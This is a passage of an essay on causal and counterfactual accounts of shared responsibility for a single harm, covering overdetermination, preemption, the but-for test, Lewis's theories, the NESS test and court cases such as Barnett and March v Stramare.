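# Shared Responsibility for a Single Harm: Causal and Counterfactual Accounts

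## Several causes of one harm

When several people's acts combine to produce a single harm, it can be hard to say what each person has done and what each owes. Courts have long faced this problem because judges have to decide who pays. Some philosophers approach it by asking what causation is and whether it comes in degrees, while others ask how much a person's responsibility depends on what they caused.

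Much of the philosophical discussion uses small invented cases, which allow one feature to vary while the rest stays fixed. Three of them, all about assassins, differ only in how the shots lead to the death:

- One Assassin: A shoots V. The bullet is deadly, and V dies.
- Two Assassins: A and B both shoot V, and the bullets strike at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed V without the other. V dies.
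- Hardy Victim: A and B both shoot V, and the bullets strike at the same moment. V is unusually tough, and only two bullets can kill him. V dies.

Sara Bernstein devised the two cases with two shooters in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* (2017). Her assassins work independently and don't know about each other, and in Hardy Victim neither knows how much V can survive. A bystander could not tell the two scenes apart, but if B had stayed at home, V would have died in Two Assassins and lived in Hardy Victim.

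### How acts combine

Hardy Victim is a case of joint causation, in which several acts together were enough for the harm and each was necessary for it. *Graded causation and moral responsibility* (Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, 2024) gives an everyday example. It takes ten units of chemicals to wipe out a species of fish in a river. Two companies dump five units each, and the species dies out.

Two Assassins is a case of overdetermination. More causes were present than were needed to produce the harm, so the harm did not depend on any single one of them. In the standard example, two vandals throw rocks that hit a window at the same time, and either rock alone would have shattered it.

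In preemption, one act produces the harm, and a backup that never took effect would have produced it if the act had not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the example of a terminally ill patient who dies because a clerical error leads her doctors to give her too much morphine. The disease would have killed her later, but almost everyone agrees that the morphine caused her death.

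In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer (2003) follows the philosopher David Lewis in treating overdetermination and preemption as two kinds of redundant causation, in which several events occur and each would have caused the effect if the others had been absent. If just one of them actually causes the effect, the case is one of preemption. If they are causally on a par, it is overdetermination, as when two rocks hit a window and neither arrives first or knocks the other off course. Being on a par does not settle whether each rock broke the window or only the two together did, and philosophers have defended both answers.

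Two questions about A's shot bring out most of the differences. The last row adds a preemption case with the same characters.

| Case | Was A's shot enough by itself? | Would V have lived if A had not fired? |
|---|---|---|
| One Assassin | Yes | Yes |
| Two Assassins | Yes | No |
| Hardy Victim | No | Yes |
| A's bullet kills V just before B's equally deadly bullet arrives | Yes | No |

The right-hand column is the but-for test, the usual legal test of causation. Two Assassins and the preemption case get the same answers, and they would also match if we asked about B's shot. So these two questions cannot distinguish preemption from overdetermination. The cases differ because the bullet that arrives too late, as Bernstein notes, presumably contributes nothing to the death. A natural explanation is that a connected process runs from A's trigger to V's death and no such process runs from B's.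 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American courts treat the two kinds of case differently. In preemption, they impose liability for the act that took effect and not for the act it forestalled. When each act was sufficient and both took effect, they hold both culpable parties liable.

Some philosophers doubt that overdetermination ever happens. Bernstein sets out and rejects their view in *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell us About Overdetermination* (2014). They argue that the two rocks are joint causes because, if the broken window is described in enough detail, both rocks were needed to break it in precisely that way. Schaffer replies that this standard counts too many things as causes. A hound baying in the distance adds a little sound to the scene of a murder and so slightly changes how the murder happens, but nobody would list the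 hound among the murder's causes. The reply seems right, at least where responsibility is at stake. A court that asks who killed V wants to know who brought about his death, not who affected the precise pattern of his wounds.

Overdetermination is more common than the example of two perfectly timed bullets suggests. Schaffer borrows an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, in which a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut. The blow was far heavier than necessary, and the chestnut would have been flattened even if part of the hammer head had been missing. Any cause that can be split into parts, each sufficient without the rest, has this structure. Another example is a river that receives several times the dose of a pollutant that its fish can survive.

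All of these are cases of token causation (also called singular causation), in which a particular event brings about another. "The drought caused the famine" is a token claim, whereas "Drowsy driving causes crashes" is a general claim about a type of event. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) contrasts asking why a particular non-smoker developed lung cancer with asking what causes cancer.

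Answering the general question may not help much with the particular one. Illari and colleagues point out that the same meal can have opposite effects on different people, so the average effect of a lunch on blood sugar does not show what Tuesday's lunch did to Jane. Lawyers call the two questions "generic causation" (can this exposure cause the disease at all?) and "individual causation" (did it cause this person's disease?). The defendant attacked the evidence on both in an English appeal over a claimant's Parkinson's disease, which the law firm CMS describes in *Causation of indivisible diseases*. Responsibility for a harm depends on the individual question, because a person may do something that generally causes deaths and still have had no part in a particular death.

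### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsible" covers much more than causation. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah Johnson retells in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, and because he drank every night, he was responsible for the loss of his ship. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court found him responsible for the lives and property lost.

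The captain's responsibility for his passengers' safety is a duty that came with his job, and he had it before anything went wrong. When people ask who is responsible for a harm that has already happened, they may mean any of four things.

One sense of being responsible for a harm is simply having caused it. The storms could be responsible for the wreck only in this sense. People can also be responsible only in this sense. In Johnson's example, a driver fails to stop at a stop sign because she is having a heart attack. Her failure to stop causes the accident, but she may be entirely free of blame.

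Outcome responsibility is a relation between an agent and a result that can ground blame, praise or a duty to compensate. It requires more than causing the result. Talbert (2024), in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, quotes a principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio that many philosophers would accept. Roughly, you are responsible for a result if you are responsible for an act that causes it and you knew or should have known that the act might do so. The principle doesn't require you to have done wrong. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from a hundred people towards one is arguably responsible for that one death, and may deserve praise for the decision.

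Whether someone deserves blame is therefore a further question, and philosophers disagree about how closely the answer follows outcome responsibility. Bernstein assumes that moral responsibility at least partly tracks blameworthiness. Talbert argues that outcomes make no difference to how much blame a person deserves. On his account, blame responds to a moral affront, which lies in the malice or disregard behind an act. The affront is the same whether or not the act causes an injury, although an injury may make us notice it more. If he is right, the assassins deserve the same blame in all three cases, and would deserve it even if every shot had missed. Any difference between the cases would then lie in how the assassins are related to V's death, not in how blameworthy they are.

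Finally, liability is what an agent may be made to pay or suffer because of a harm. An agent can be liable without being at fault. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for the damage done by a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. Talbert allows that someone who knowingly causes harm might have a special duty to compensate the victim even where blame would be out of place. The compensation a victim receives is normally supposed to add up to the loss, so what one wrongdoer pays can depend on what the others pay. We should not assume without argument that responsibility also has a fixed total to be divided among wrongdoers.

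### What the assassin cases hold fixed

People talk as though outcome responsibility comes in degrees. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman suggests that it varies along three dimensions.

The causal dimension is how much the agent's act contributed to the outcome. The agential dimension is the strength of the connection between the agent and the act. A kleptomaniac who compulsively takes someone's watch causes the owner's loss, but has too little control over the act to be responsible for it. The epistemic dimension concerns what the agent could foresee. Suppose a woman takes her dog to the park on a bright day and lightning kills it. She freely chose to go, and the dog would be alive if she had not, but she could not reasonably have foreseen the lightning.

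A low score on any of these can reduce or eliminate responsibility, so in real cases it is hard to tell which one explains a difference in responsibility. If one of two polluters seems less responsible than the other, this might be because it released less, a regulator left it little choice, or its managers could not have known what the chemical would do. The assassin cases rule out the last two explanations, since A shoots freely in all three, with the same intention and beliefs. Bernstein explicitly treats the agents in her pair of cases as equal in their intentions, duties and expectations.

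This is also why it matters that V's toughness is a secret. If A knew that one bullet could not kill V, and believed he was firing alone, he would expect V to survive. The cases would then differ in the epistemic dimension as well as the causal one. But A expects his own bullet to be enough, though in Hardy Victim he is wrong. So if his responsibility for the death varies between cases, the variation has to come from the causal dimension.

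### Apples and deaths

How to measure a causal contribution depends a great deal on the kind of outcome. In *Causation comes in degrees*, Demirtas (2022) imagines two orchard workers who have to pick 1,000 apples in a day. Suzy picks 600 and Billy picks 400. It seems natural to say that Suzy contributed more, and we can count the apples to find out how much more. This measure does not depend on effort. Demirtas stipulates that the two may have worked equally long and be equally tired, and that Suzy simply worked more cleverly.

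The orchard case is easy because its outcome is divisible. Each of the thousand apples has one picker, so we can attribute the result one apple at a time. A harm can be divisible in the same way. If two people steal different goods from a shop, each causes the loss of the goods they take.

A death is an indivisible harm, since no part of it can be traced to one contributor alone. Demirtas concedes in a note that it is difficult to see how talk of portions would apply when several people kill someone. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs respond by distinguishing two ideas that are conflated in the orchard example: causing a portion of an outcome and causing the whole outcome to some degree. Suzy caused a portion, 60 per cent of the apples, and one might also say that she contributed to the total to degree 0.6. Only the idea of a degree is available for a death. If A's contribution to V's death has a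 size, it has to be the size of a contribution to the whole death, which cannot be found by counting parts.

An indivisible harm is easy to miss when its causes come in measurable amounts. Suppose one company dumps nine of the ten units of chemicals that wipe out the fish, and another company dumps one. The first company released nine tenths of the chemicals, but it does not follow that it caused nine tenths of the extinction, because an extinction cannot be divided. English courts face the same problem in medicine. The law report of the Parkinson's appeal, published by ICLR, defines an indivisible disease as one whose severity, once a person has it, does not depend on the total amount of the agent that caused it. If a disease gets worse with every dose, a court can at least try to match each employer's share of the exposure to a share of the disability, but an indivisible disease has no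 such shares of disability to match.

The difficulties therefore concentrate on indivisible harms. The first is to determine who is a cause at all, which is already hard in Two Assassins, where V would still have died if either assassin alone had held his fire. The next is to decide which causes are relevant, since V's death also depended on the gunsmith, the clear line of sight and V's being out that day. It makes sense to ask how much each cause contributed only once the relevant causes have been identified, and philosophers disagree even about whether A contributes more in Two Assassins or in Hardy Victim. The last difficulty is to decide whether someone who contributed less to a death is less responsible for it, and whether he should pay less.

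## The but-for test and where it fails

Under the but-for test, an act caused a harm if and only if the harm would not have happened without the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the test is appealing because it depends on whether a person made a difference. If we blame people more for doing harm than for merely trying to, it seems to matter whether the harm would have happened anyway.

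The English case Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee (1968) shows the test working well. Early on New Year's Day 1966, three night-watchmen drank tea and began to vomit. They went to a hospital emergency department at about eight, but the doctor on duty did not see them and told the nurse by telephone to send them home to their own doctors. One of the men, Mr Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later, and his widow sued. The judge found that the hospital had fallen short of the care it owed him. But even if the hospital had admitted him, there was little or no chance that he would have received the antidote in time. The hospital was not liable, because its carelessness had not caused his death.

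### Lewis's counterfactual theory

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if things had been different. The judge in Barnett had to decide whether such a claim was true. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) explained what makes counterfactuals true and then used them to define causation. His is the best known counterfactual theory of causation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

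Lewis compares possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone, by their overall similarity to the actual world. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world where A and C both happen is more like ours than any world where A happens without C. It is also trivially true if A is impossible. In Barnett, the relevant world is one where the doctor sees Mr Barnett and everything else stays as close as possible to what happened. The arsenic is still in his body, and the antidote still takes as long to arrive. He would have survived in a world where he never drank the tea, but that world differs from the actual one more than is needed for the doctor to see him. Lewis accepted that similarity is vague and that causation is somewhat vague as a result.

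On Lewis's definition, when two events c and e have both occurred, e depends causally on c if e would not have occurred without c. The events must be distinct, meaning they have no part in common. Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, gives the example of a loudspeaker howling with feedback. The howl would not have occurred without itself, but that does not make the whole howl its own cause.

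This is a more detailed version of the but-for test, but Lewis thought an event could fail the test and still be a cause. On his account, either dependence or a chain of dependence is enough for causation. If d depends on c, and e depends on d, then c is a cause of e, even if e would have happened without c.

### Too many causes

In Hardy Victim, where V dies only because two bullets hit him, each assassin passes the test. This is the right result, but V's decision to go out that day and the meeting of A's parents also pass. In *Some Thoughts About Causation*, the Australian judge Jackson writes that we can describe what the killer did in an ordinary shooting at several levels of detail, including aiming the gun, and that at each level there is something without which the killing would not have occurred.

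Lewis accepted this. When a sceptic objected that a counterfactual theory makes his birth a cause of his death, Lewis replied that it is one, and that we seldom say so because it is too obvious to mention. He wanted to explain what makes something one of the causes of an event, and did not address how people single out one as "the" cause. That limit is reasonable for a theory of causation, but a court also has to select among the causes.

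Even wrongful acts can pass the but-for test too easily. Another Australian judge, Edelman (2015), in *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, discusses a taxi driver who speeds, breaking an agreement with the passenger, and whose taxi is then hit by a falling tree. At a lawful speed the taxi would have been somewhere else when the tree fell, so the speeding passes the test, even though speeding does not make a falling tree any more likely to hit a car.

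The test also has only two results, pass and fail, so it can't rank the causes that pass. In the river example, the company that dumps nine of the ten units of chemicals passes, and so do the company that dumps one and whoever built the factories.

### Too few causes

Overdetermination creates the opposite problem. Suppose three walkers find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree trunk. Two people can lift it, but all three lift with equal force and free the jogger.

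| How many walkers lift | Does the jogger get free? |
|---|---|
| Three | Yes |
| Any two | Yes |
| Only one | No |

If we take away any one walker, the other two still free the jogger. So none of the three passes the test, which implies that none of them caused the rescue. This result is hard to believe. If only two walkers had lifted, each would have been necessary and so would have passed. When the third joins in, the other two do exactly what they would have done anyway, but now they fail the test.

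We might ask whether each act was sufficient rather than necessary. That would work in Two Assassins, where either bullet was enough to kill V, but not here, since no walker can lift the trunk alone.

If three companies pollute a river, and any two of the discharges would have killed the fish, each company can truthfully say that the fish would have died even without its discharge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts still impose liability in such cases.

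### Describing the harm more finely

One way to repair the test is to describe the harm more precisely. Some precision is necessary anyway, because everyone dies eventually. If the harm were only that V died at some time, no killer would count as a cause under the test. Lewis (2000) makes this point in *Causation as Influence* about the outlaw Ned Kelly, who would have died eventually without the hanging, but would have died a different death.

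The repair takes this much further and includes the exact time and manner of the harm. Three people raise a trunk slightly faster than two, so the jogger's escape at that precise moment depended on each of them. In the postscripts, Lewis calls an event "fragile" to the extent that it could not have happened at another time or in another way. He then considers an extremely fragile death, that of a man shot by eight soldiers in a firing squad. Seven bullets would have produced a minutely different death, so each soldier passes the test. But suppose a ninth soldier was too gentle to shoot. Nine bullets would also have produced a minutely different death, so he passes too and counts as having caused the death by not shooting.

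The strict standard also counts trivial factors as causes, even where nothing is redundant, as with the baying of a hound during a murder. In another of Lewis's examples, a man called Boddie eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. Poison enters the blood more slowly from a full stomach, so the dinner slightly changes when and how Boddie dies, but we don't want to say that it killed him. We could use the strict standard only when looking for redundant causes and the ordinary one elsewhere, but we would then need a rule for switching between them. In 1986 Lewis called the work of explaining such a double standard "not so much unfinished as unbegun".

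A court also cannot choose whichever description of the harm gives the answer it wants. Edelman describes the English case Performance Cars v Abraham, in which Mr Abraham carelessly drove into a Rolls-Royce. Someone else had already damaged the same panel and was liable for the repair. Mr Abraham caused a dent but no financial loss, because the panel already needed repairing. A claim in negligence requires a loss, so the harm that mattered was the financial loss rather than the dent, and he did not have to pay.

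### Testing the group

Another repair is to apply the test to several acts together, without changing the description of the harm. If none of the walkers had lifted the trunk, the jogger would have stayed under it, so their combined efforts pass the test. J. L. Mackie proposed this for cases of overdetermination and called the acts a "cluster".

Mackie's proposal answers one worry about the but-for test. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither fire passes the test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that we would have to say that nobody and nothing caused the house to burn. Under Mackie's proposal, the two fires together caused it. The encyclopedia objects that two arsonists who know nothing of each other don't do anything together, and that we cannot treat them as acting in concert just to save the test. But a group of events can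 be a cause without anyone acting in concert. Lewis similarly suggests that the cause is the larger event made up of both acts.

The more serious difficulty is that the group test does not distinguish the members who were causes from those who were not. A group made up of the three walkers and a bystander who only watched also passes. We could exclude the bystander by looking only at the smallest groups that pass. These are the three pairs of walkers, since one walker cannot lift the trunk if the other two hold back. Every walker belongs to two of the pairs, so all three would count as causes.

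This rule gives the wrong answer about preemption, though. Suppose A's bullet kills V just before B's equally deadly bullet arrives. Neither shot passes the but-for test alone, so the smallest group that passes contains both, and the rule counts B as a cause of a death that happened before B's bullet arrived.

The law may rule out the group test anyway. In Burrage v United States, which Edelman also discusses, a man died after a long binge on several drugs, including heroin that Burrage had supplied. He might have died without the heroin. The drugs together caused his death, but the statute required the death to result from the use of "that substance". The US Supreme Court therefore applied the but-for test to the heroin alone, and the heroin did not meet it.

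### Following the chain

Lewis designed chains of dependence to handle preemption, and they solve some cases. Suppose A poisons V's coffee at 9:00. B was going to poison it at 9:30, but sees that A has already done it and goes home. V drinks the coffee at 10:00 and dies. A's act fails the but-for test, because B would otherwise have poisoned V. But A's poison was in the cup at 9:45 only because A put it there, and V's death depended on that poison being there, because B had gone home by then. These two steps form a chain, so A caused the death.

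For Lewis, in the closest world where the poison is not in the cup at a quarter to ten, A still poisoned the coffee and the poison somehow disappeared. Someone might object that if the poison had not been in the cup then, A would not have put it there, and so B would have acted, but Lewis rejects this kind of backward reasoning.

This is a case of early preemption, in which the backup drops out well before the harm occurs. In late preemption, only the harm itself stops the backup. In Lewis's standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. If Suzy's rock had vanished at any point on its way, Billy's would have broken the bottle. The shattering therefore depends on no intermediate event, so no chain of dependence connects it to Suzy's throw. The same is true when A's bullet arrives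 just ahead of B's. Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, calls preemption an insurmountable obstacle to this version of the theory.

Chains may also help with overdetermination. In 1973 Lewis set such cases aside because he had no firm opinions about them. By 1986 a paper by Martin Bunzl had persuaded him that many of them contain an intermediate event that needed all the redundant causes. In the jogger case, this could be the trunk's brisk movement, which took three people. If the jogger's escape depended on that movement, a chain connects each walker to the escape. But this only works if a slower lift would have been a different event, and Lewis admitted that such questions may have no right answer. The solution therefore still relies on describing an event in fine detail, though that event is now the trunk's movement instead of the harm.

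### Causation as influence

Before he changed his theory more radically, Lewis tried another way of dealing with late preemption. He suggested that Suzy's throw counts as a cause because the shattering would have depended on the same throw in the same conditions without Billy. He gave this up because of an example in which a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the senior officer, so they advance because of the major's order. But nothing need interrupt the effect of the sergeant's order, and the soldiers would have obeyed it without the major. The suggestion therefore wrongly counts the sergeant's order as a cause.

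The theory in *Causation as Influence* looks at how and when an effect occurs as well as whether it occurs. An alteration of an event is a version of it, or a similar event in its place, with every detail of time and manner fixed. C influences E if there is a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of C (C1, C2 and so on) and a range of alterations of E (E1, E2 and so on), at least some of them different, such that:

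- if C1 had occurred, E1 would have occurred;
- if C2 had occurred, E2 would have occurred;
- and so on through the range.

C causes E if C influences E directly or through a chain of influence.

If Suzy had thrown a little earlier, or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, but they would have ignored a different order from the sergeant. The theory seems to work for the jogger too, because the trunk would have moved differently if any one walker had pulled harder or started later.

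However, the problem of trivial causes returns, because Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's and so has some influence on the shattering. Lewis replied that we can ignore such influences, just as we can call a box empty when it contains a little dust. Suzy's influence is so much greater than Billy's that we speak of the difference in degree as if it were all or nothing.

That reply is less convincing for Boddie's dinner, which could delay his death by an hour. Lewis was willing to count an event that delays an effect as one of its causes. A host who innocently served the dinner would then be at least a minor cause of the death. This may be acceptable in a general theory of causation, but it makes influence a poor guide to who killed Boddie.

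The theory may also miss real causes. *Strevens's Counterexample to Lewis's "Causation as Influence", and Degrees of Causation* (Goh, 2020) discusses a case devised by Michael Strevens. Sylvie and Bruno fire identical lead balls at a jar, Bruno directly and Sylvie after two ricochets. The balls collide in mid-air and swap paths, so Sylvie's ball breaks the jar and Bruno's flies off. If Sylvie had fired slightly earlier or at a slightly different angle, the balls would have missed each other and Bruno's would have broken the jar in the same way. Her shot therefore has no substantial direct influence on the shattering, even though her ball breaks the jar.

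Sungho Choi replied that a chain of influence runs through the state of Sylvie's ball just before the collision, since a change in the ball's mass or shape would have changed how the jar broke. Goh argues that even if Choi is right, the theory makes Sylvie's shot much less of a cause than Bruno's, although her shot seems to be at least as much of a cause as his.

### March v Stramare

Judges have dealt with the same problems without a complete theory of causation. At about one in the morning on 15 March 1985, a truck was parked along the centre line of a six-lane road in Adelaide with its hazard lights on. A man named March, who was drunk and speeding, drove into the back of it. The trial judge put 70 per cent of the responsibility on March and 30 per cent on the truck driver and his employer. The state's appeal court held that March's own negligence alone caused his injuries. In 1991 the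 High Court of Australia restored the trial judge's decision.

Under the but-for test, the badly parked truck and the bad driving were clearly both causes here, since the accident would not have happened without both. But Chief Justice Mason used the case to explain why he did not accept that the test "ever was or now should become the exclusive test" of causation in negligence (quoted on the website Survive Law).

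Mason was concerned that the but-for test can include too much or exclude too much. It can include a defendant who, like the speeding taxi driver, does no more than bring the victim to the place where an accident happens. It can also include a wrong when a later act seems to break its connection to the harm. In M'Kew v Holland, a man whose leg had been weak since a negligently caused injury tried to go down a steep staircase without help or a handrail. The court held that this decision broke the chain of causation, although the original negligence passes the but-for test. The test excludes too much when a harm has two or more sufficient causes. Mason thought courts should decide such questions by common sense, with room for value judgements and public policy.

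Justice McHugh agreed that the truck driver was liable but wanted to keep the but-for test as the only test of causation. He argued that when a court excuses someone whose negligence was necessary for the harm, it is making a value judgement about responsibility and should say so.

Edelman agrees with McHugh. He points out that common sense had led the High Court and the state appeal court to opposite conclusions in this case. In his view, an act is a cause of an outcome if and only if it was necessary for that outcome. So the taxi driver and the defendant in M'Kew did cause harm, and whether they should be liable is a separate question. Where two acts were each sufficient, neither was necessary, so neither was a cause, and a court that imposes liability must justify it on grounds other than causation.

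Courts sometimes impose liability on a defendant whose conduct fails the but-for test. Iraqi Airways kept aircraft that Iraqi forces had seized from Kuwait Airways, and coalition bombing later destroyed them. The House of Lords made Iraqi Airways pay damages even though Kuwait Airways would have lost the aircraft whatever Iraqi Airways did. Australian legislation has since moved towards Edelman's view by making but-for causation the normal requirement while allowing exceptions.

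Separating causation from liability makes a court's reasons easier to see, but late preemption is a problem for Edelman's position. When A's bullet kills V just before B's arrives, both shots fail the but-for test, yet the courts hold only A liable. Edelman would need a rule that imposes liability without causation on A but not on B. The obvious reason for treating them differently is causal, since A's bullet killed V.

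### How much the failures matter

A more modest defence of the but-for test treats it as a sign of causation rather than a definition of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to diagnosing an illness from a pattern of spots, which can be a reliable sign even though the illness does not consist in having spots. Similarly, the test can serve courts well from day to day even if some causes fail it. Lewis himself thought that causation without dependence is rare. An Australian judgment quoted in Hearsay's *The shifting of onus fallacy* similarly describes the test as a "negative criterion" which commonly, but not always, rules out causation when an act fails it.

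We can also often recognise a misleading result by asking why the harm would have happened anyway when an act fails the test. In Barnett, no treatment would have come in time. In the jogger case, two other people were lifting the same trunk. If the reason is surplus causes, or a backup ready to take over, we should not trust the result.

This is a good defence of the test for disputes about one careless act and one injury. It is weaker when many people contribute to a harm, because surplus causes are common in such cases. Each of thousands of polluters may also say that its own share was too small to matter. The defence also doesn't address the excess of causes. Every harm has many necessary conditions, so we must choose among them on some other basis.

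The test also cannot explain why its negative results are sometimes wrong. We think each walker helped free the jogger, so we must have some other idea of what a cause is. Perhaps each walker was a cause because each was necessary to a pair strong enough to lift the trunk. The NESS test generalizes this idea, counting an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result.

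## Tests that look for a sufficient set

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The idea behind the test goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who pointed out in 1843 that an effect hardly ever follows from one condition alone. Striking a match produces a flame only if the match is dry and oxygen is present. Mill held that laws of nature connect whole sets of conditions to their effects, and that our interests determine which member of the set we call "the cause".

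In 1959 the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré used this idea to explain what makes something a cause of a particular event. If a condition belongs to a group of conditions that were jointly sufficient for the harm, they wrote, "it is necessary because it is required to complete this set", even if the harm would have happened without it. Wright and Puppe (2016) write in *Causation: Linguistic, Philosophical, Legal and Economic* that lawyers took little notice of this definition because Hart and Honoré's book was mainly about how ordinary speech separates causes from mere conditions.

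J. L. Mackie gave the idea its best-known philosophical form in 1965. He defined an INUS condition as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. One of his examples was a short circuit that starts a house fire. The short circuit is insufficient, since a fire also needs oxygen and something flammable. But it is a necessary part of the set, because the other conditions would not have started the fire without it. The whole set is sufficient but unnecessary, since an arsonist could have burned the house down instead.

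Mackie did not apply his definition to overdetermination, although it seems well suited to it. Wright and Puppe report that he used INUS conditions to describe causal laws and kept the but-for test for particular events. This would explain why he attributed an overdetermined harm to the whole cluster of acts rather than to each act.

The American legal scholar Richard Wright named the NESS test in 1985 and applied it to particular events. The German criminal lawyer Ingeborg Puppe had published a similar account in 1980, and neither knew of the other's work at the time.

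### Weak and strong versions

Suppose that c and e are events that both happened. Under the weak NESS test, c is a cause of e if there is a set of events such that:

- the set is sufficient for e;
- c belongs to the set;
- every event in the set actually happened; and
- the set would not be sufficient without c.

The strong NESS test makes the last condition stricter. Removing any member of the set, not just c, must make the set insufficient.

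We can apply both versions to the three walkers, Ann, Ben and Cal, who lift a tree trunk off a jogger when two would have been enough. The set of all three lifts is sufficient, but it does not make Ann's lift a cause, because it would still be sufficient without hers. So we try the set of just Ann's and Ben's lifts. Both lifts happened, and two people can raise the trunk, but Ben can't raise it alone. Ann's lift is therefore a cause under the weak test. It is also a cause under the strong test, because Ben's lift is necessary to the pair too. The same reasoning applies to Ben's and Cal's lifts.

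Suppose a child was picking up twigs nearby, and we add the child to the set of Ann and Ben. The weak test still accepts the set as showing that Ann's lift was a cause, because the set would not be sufficient without her. The strong test rejects the set because it would be sufficient without the child. Neither version counts the child as a cause, because any sufficient set that includes the child would still be sufficient without them.

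The two versions pick out the same causes as long as adding events to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If c is necessary for a set to be sufficient, we can remove the set's unnecessary members one at a time until only necessary ones remain, and c will be among them. The choice between the versions matters when we count the sets, as some measures of causal contribution require.

In Two Assassins, one set contains A's shot and the surrounding conditions, such as V's being alive and in the line of fire, but not B's shot. This set is sufficient for V's death, but would not be without A's shot. So A's shot is a cause, and a matching set shows that B's is too. The table leaves out the surrounding conditions.

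| Case | Smallest sufficient sets | Causes under NESS | Causes under the but-for test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Assassin | A's shot | A's shot | A's shot |
| Two Assassins | A's shot; B's shot | Both shots | Neither shot |
| Hardy Victim | A's and B's shots together | Both shots | Both shots |
| Three walkers | Each pair of lifts | All three lifts | None of the lifts |

Wright and Puppe argue that leaving a condition out of the set doesn't mean assuming that it did not exist, so we can omit B's shot without pretending that B stayed at home. We do have to check that the omitted event didn't prevent anything in the set from happening. B's shot passes this check because it did nothing to stop A's bullet from killing V.

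The test is especially useful when there are many contributors. In Warren v Parkhurst, a 1904 New York case, twenty-six mill owners discharged sewage into a creek, and the stench made a property downstream useless. The court called each discharge "merely nominal" but held that all the defendants had caused the injury. Hart and Honoré seem to have assumed that a cause must be either necessary for the harm or sufficient without its competitors. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, points out that these discharges were neither. Suppose it took twenty of them to ruin the property. Each discharge then belongs to a set of exactly twenty that is enough to ruin the property but would not be enough without that discharge, so each is a cause.

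### What "sufficient" means

The main objection to the test concerns preemption. Fumerton and Kress (2001) argue in *Causation and the Law* that "sufficient" is ambiguous and that neither plausible meaning gives Wright what he needs.

A set of conditions is lawfully sufficient for a result if the conditions and the laws of nature together entail it. Conditions can be sufficient in this sense without causing the result. For example, we can work out a flagpole's height from the angle of the sun and the length of the pole's shadow, but the shadow doesn't cause the pole to be that tall.

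Suppose that a woman drinks a deadly poison with no antidote, and a gunman shoots her dead before it takes effect. The poison, the facts about her body and the laws of nature together entail that she will be dead by the end of the day. Without the poison, the rest of this set does not entail her death. The poison therefore passes the NESS test, although the bullet killed her.

Fumerton and Kress make the same point about a case Wright discussed. A collapsed bridge blocks a river and prevents a ship from reaching port on time. A second bridge, further up the river, has also collapsed. Wright said that the second collapse was not part of any sufficient set, because a fallen bridge delays a ship only if the ship reaches it. But the second bridge blocks the only channel, and the ship is below it. These facts entail that the ship will not arrive on time, whether or not it reaches the second bridge.

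Wright could instead require a set to be causally sufficient, meaning that it must actually bring about the result. The preempted poison and the second bridge would then fail the test. But we would need to know what causation is to apply the test. Fumerton and Kress say that this is "nearly tantamount to defining causation as causation".

In his reply, Wright accepted that he should have been more explicit. By "sufficient" he means that every condition in the relevant causal generalization actually existed. He applies this to a case where one fire burns down a house before a second fire arrives. The generalization about how fires destroy houses requires the fire to reach the house while it is still standing, and only the first fire met this condition. Wright and Puppe later gave the same answer for a victim who drinks poison but is beheaded with an axe before the poison takes effect. Every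 condition for death by bleeding existed, but some of the conditions for death by poisoning did not.

This gives the right verdict on the late fire and the poison, but it relies on knowing which generalizations are causal. Wright and Puppe turn to Mill for that. He thought we discover laws of nature by observation and experiment, for instance by changing one condition while keeping the others fixed. On this view, we can learn how a poison kills before we know whether it killed this woman. Fumerton and Kress had anticipated this kind of answer. Some philosophers think causal laws are generalizations about particular cases of causing, and if they are right, we cannot use the laws to explain what causing is.

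The NESS test is still a workable way of deciding cases despite the objection. It turns the question of whether the poison killed her into questions about how the poison kills and whether each stage of that process took place, which a toxicologist can often answer. But the test is incomplete as a definition of causation, because it explains particular causes using causal laws and does not explain the laws themselves.

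Fumerton and Kress also argue that the test fails if the world is not deterministic. Jones plants a bomb that goes off when a radioactive element decays, which could take a minute or two thousand years. It explodes after five minutes. Nothing guaranteed this, so planting the bomb seems not to belong to any sufficient set. But the set can include the decay, since it also occurred. The bomb and the decay together were enough for the explosion, and the decay would have been harmless without the bomb. The objection is stronger where chance enters at the last step, since no earlier set of events is then sufficient.

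### Causal models

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl tried to avoid disputes about words like "sufficient" by defining causation within a mathematical model. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, introduces their definition with an example in which lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a lit match, and a forest burns.

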